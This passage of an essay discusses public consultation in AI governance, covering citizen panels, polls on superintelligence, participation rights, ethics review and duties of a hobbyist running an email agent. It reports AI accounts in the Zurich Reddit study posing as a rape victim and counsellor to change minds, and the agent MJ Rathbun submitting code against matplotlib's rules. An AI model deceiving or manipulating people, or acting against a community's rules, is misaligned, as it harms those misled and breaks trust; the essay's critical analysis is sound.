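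The European Union and California have also consulted the public. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans, who discussed several subjects, including AI, and made 23 recommendations. The European Commission says these will inform its work. California opened a questionnaire on AI and jobs to the whole state in May 2026. People who choose to fill in a questionnaire may differ from those who don't, so the state planned to follow it with discussions among a smaller group that reflects its workforce, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). The questionnaire closed on 2 July, and Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) describes the discussions as under way.

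Supporters hope that such exercises will restore trust. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 while officials introduced new digital ways to consult citizens. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so consultation may explain only a small part of the rise.

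### Advice and the power to decide

In all of these exercises, the organiser or a government could reject what people recommended. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a useful distinction between three roles for the workers who rate a chatbot's answers during training. If they apply the company's own views to new cases, the company may overrule them whenever it likes. If they supply evidence, the company should consider it but may give other considerations more weight. If they have authority, their decision gives the company a reason to act even if it thinks they are wrong.

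Coyne thinks people can have such authority only if they form a random or representative sample and the company agrees to be bound. By that standard, OpenAI's survey provided evidence rather than authority. Anthropic's experiment came closer to giving people authority because it used a formula to choose the rules, but those rules applied only to a research model.

Advice can still be valuable. Nobody elected the 29 people in Snohomish County, but the council members who will consider their proposals have to face voters. Ireland put an assembly's advice to a public vote. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in May 2018 voters approved the change in a referendum by 66% to 34%.

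### Who would measure "strong public buy-in"?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people later added their names.

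The statement doesn't specify who would measure buy-in, what share of the public must agree for it to count as strong, or which public should decide. The choice of public matters a great deal. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a bare majority of them is about 2% of the people who would bear the risk. A worldwide majority could approve superintelligence even if every American opposed it. If every country had to agree, any one government could block it permanently.

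Polls are the obvious instrument, but their results depend heavily on the question:

| Poll of US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
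| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | Which view of developing superhuman AI is closest to yours? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

(The questions are in shortened form.)

Someone who is more concerned than excited about AI might still want it developed faster, for example because she has an illness it could help to cure. Carnegie California (2025) similarly found anxiety and uncertainty among Californians, but people can be anxious about AI without opposing a particular model. Gallup's question is closer to a policy question, though it doesn't specify what the rules would contain. Rose cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans called it urgent for the government to pursue regulation, but regulation could mean anything from labels on chatbots to a ban.

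The institute's own poll is closest to the statement it was promoting, but the 64% combines people who chose "never" with people who chose "not until it is proven safe", who might approve after such proof. The combined figure therefore doesn't show how much buy-in proof of safety could bring. With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the wording matters much more than the sample size.

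A more credible poll would repeat the same questions every year, be run by a pollster with no stake in the answer, and describe a specific proposal with its expected benefits and dangers. Even then its results would only be advisory. A legislature or a referendum would have to decide, and people would need a way to withdraw their approval if the evidence changed. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights suggested starting with the legislature. In September 2026 it recommended prohibitions that would extend to developing superintelligence and proposed consulting the public about the details, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

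### A right to take part, or a right to object?

Some researchers want to give people much more than a consultation. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that everyone AI affects has a right to help shape it, because AI is becoming part of society's infrastructure, like schools or water, and because the public produced the data. They describe four tiers of participation. In the first, people are only customers. In the second, companies invite feedback. In the third, governments set the rules, and in the fourth, citizens control a system's data and aims through bodies such as local councils and data trusts.

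One of their nine examples is an organisation about the size of Ruth's charity. Its donors, volunteers and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm that decides where donations go. In a test on past records, the algorithm allocated more than staff had to poorer areas with less access to food. That is encouraging, though the test did not show what happened to anyone afterwards.

Mushkani and colleagues also want communities to fine-tune models for local needs, so their view supports Ruth's project, but it would have tenants help choose the letters and decide what the agent is for. This makes sense for a tool that acts in the tenants' name, but less sense for an adapter that never leaves Ruth's laptop, since it affects nobody who could claim a share in controlling it.

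Participation also takes time that many tenants don't have, and an organiser can use it for show. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a company that runs a consultation usually decides who takes part and what they may discuss. They argue that people also need ways to challenge a decision, as citizens can challenge a government through courts and ombudsmen. Such a challenge can come from someone the organiser never thought to invite.

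They name three conditions for this: people must be able to organise, no one party can hold all the power, and people must have independent information. Ruth's tenants have none of these. They don't know one another, Ruth would judge complaints about her own agent, and she holds the only complete record of what it sent. A tenants' association, a manager who handles complaints and a saved copy of every email would do much to meet these conditions, and would cost much less than an assembly.

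The right to object is also limited, because people can often use it only after the damage is done. Scott Shambaugh could reply publicly to the AI agent MJ Rathbun, but he couldn't make its anonymous operator answer to anyone. If nobody can withdraw a model, objecting after its release is useless.

Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, has the opposite worry, that the public will have too much control. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He argues that if a quarter of people like an AI product and half hate it, that is no reason to forbid it. He adds that a model trained to match the median American's views would give uncertain answers about evolution.

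The same could happen to individual projects. A majority might refuse to allow a model that writes gay romances or explains how to get an abortion, and might never vote to fund one for a language with few speakers. Masley does accept democratic control over dangers that everyone shares, and compares them to a neighbour owning nuclear weapons. This distinction is right, but it doesn't settle every case, because people who dislike a use of AI can usually find some harm to blame on it. To forbid a use, a majority should have to show that the use endangers others, not just that people find it disgusting or disapprove of it.

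### Why ethics boards rarely reach individuals

Research ethics is the one field with long experience of asking people before an experiment. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule requires a board to review research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. Many universities apply the rule to all their research, but it doesn't cover a hobbyist who pays for everything herself. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge, so Ruth's agent would fall outside it even with federal funding.

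The rule doesn't always cover companies either. In 2012 Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds to find out whether moods spread between people. Cornell University, where two of the study's authors had worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

Maryland has closed part of this gap. Since 2002 its law has required anyone who does research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds the work. If Yannic Kilcher had run GPT-4chan from Baltimore as a research project, he would probably have needed a review board's approval. Commercial boards review outsiders' projects for a fee, often thousands of dollars. But Kilcher called his bots a prank, and someone in Maryland could avoid the law by doing the same.

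A board's review also doesn't guarantee that anyone asks the participants. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue against their opinions. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by AI. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity and politics of the member being answered from that person's earlier posts. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent.

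The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the researchers told the forum's moderators about the project in the spring of 2025, members were furious, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. In a draft, they had claimed that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones.

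The researchers argued that they couldn't have asked for consent without spoiling the experiment. Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent if the research would otherwise be impracticable, the risk is minimal, and the waiver doesn't harm the participants' rights or welfare. Inventing a rape victim to win an argument seems unlikely to meet those conditions. The researchers could also have used old posts from the same forum without publishing the replies there, as OpenAI had already done to test its models.

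The Zurich case resembles Kilcher's, although only the Zurich case had an institution behind it. The Zurich review identified the problems in advance, which nobody did for Kilcher, but it failed because nobody had to act on its findings. An optional ethics service for hobbyists would have the same weakness, but it could still help people who want advice.

### What amateur biologists agreed among themselves

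Amateur biologists have tried to govern themselves without a board. In 2011, members of community laboratories in Europe and North America met in London and San Francisco and wrote two short codes of ethics. Under both codes, people should work safely, share their work openly and use biology only for peaceful purposes. Neither code includes a penalty or requires anyone to ask permission.

The codes work partly because most amateur biologists spend at least some of their time in shared spaces. When Daniel Grushkin, Todd Kuiken and Piers Millet surveyed 305 of them in 2013, only 8% worked exclusively at home. A shared laboratory can require members to be trained, inspect their experiments or turn them away. Ruth, however, works on her laptop. A forum such as r/LocalLLaMA could adopt a code, but anyone it banned would lose only access to its discussions.

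There is also little evidence that the codes prevented harm. Amateurs have not caused a serious outbreak, but few of them could have caused one even if there had been no codes. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher who sold gene-editing kits, injected himself with gene-editing material in front of an audience. Germany is stricter and forbids genetic engineering outside licensed laboratories, with fines of up to €50,000.

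The most useful thing to copy is the free service that went with the codes, which let amateurs send questions to volunteer biosafety professionals through the website DIYbio.org. Volunteers at a similar service for AI could have told Ruth in one evening to remove the tenants' names from her letters and to read the agent's emails before they went out.

### A duty to consult that one person could carry out

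No individual can consult the public. Paying 1,000 people $15 each for an hour costs $15,000, while the 20-minute fine-tuning job costs 91 cents. When a whole society bears a risk, the government has to organise the consultation and turn the result into a rule, which individuals then have a duty to follow. A person at home can reasonably ask the particular people her project affects, and how much she should ask depends on what she does.

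Private use should not require consulting anyone about the model itself. If the training data describe identifiable people, as Ruth's letters do, she should ask them or remove the details that identify them. Removing the details is usually easier, and it protects the tenants if someone steals the laptop.

Publishing a model affects strangers whom its maker can't identify, so the maker can seldom ask them first. For an ordinary adapter, it should be enough to describe the training data and any known faults, and to give an address for objections. Ruth should also tell the charity, because its work and reputation are involved. If a model has a dangerous ability that no public model has, objections after publication would come too late. Its maker should consult several independent experts beforehand and, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, hesitate if most of them are against it.

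Someone like Ruth needs to do the most when her agent acts on other people, even though she may not have trained anything. Before she connects it to her email account, she could show sample letters to her manager, five tenants and a couple of landlords. Once it is running, it should identify itself as a machine, offer a human contact and stop writing to anyone who asks it to stop. An agent that writes to 20,000 strangers should need far more checking than one that writes to ten.

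The people affected have often already said what they allow. The members of r/changemyview had banned undisclosed AI comments before the Zurich researchers posted any, and matplotlib required a human to take part in every contribution before the agent MJ Rathbun submitted one. Reading a community's rules takes a few minutes, and obeying them would have prevented both disputes. If a community has no rule, the operator can ask whoever runs it. If nobody replies, the operator should keep the agent out, because volunteers don't owe an answer to everyone who wants to experiment on them.
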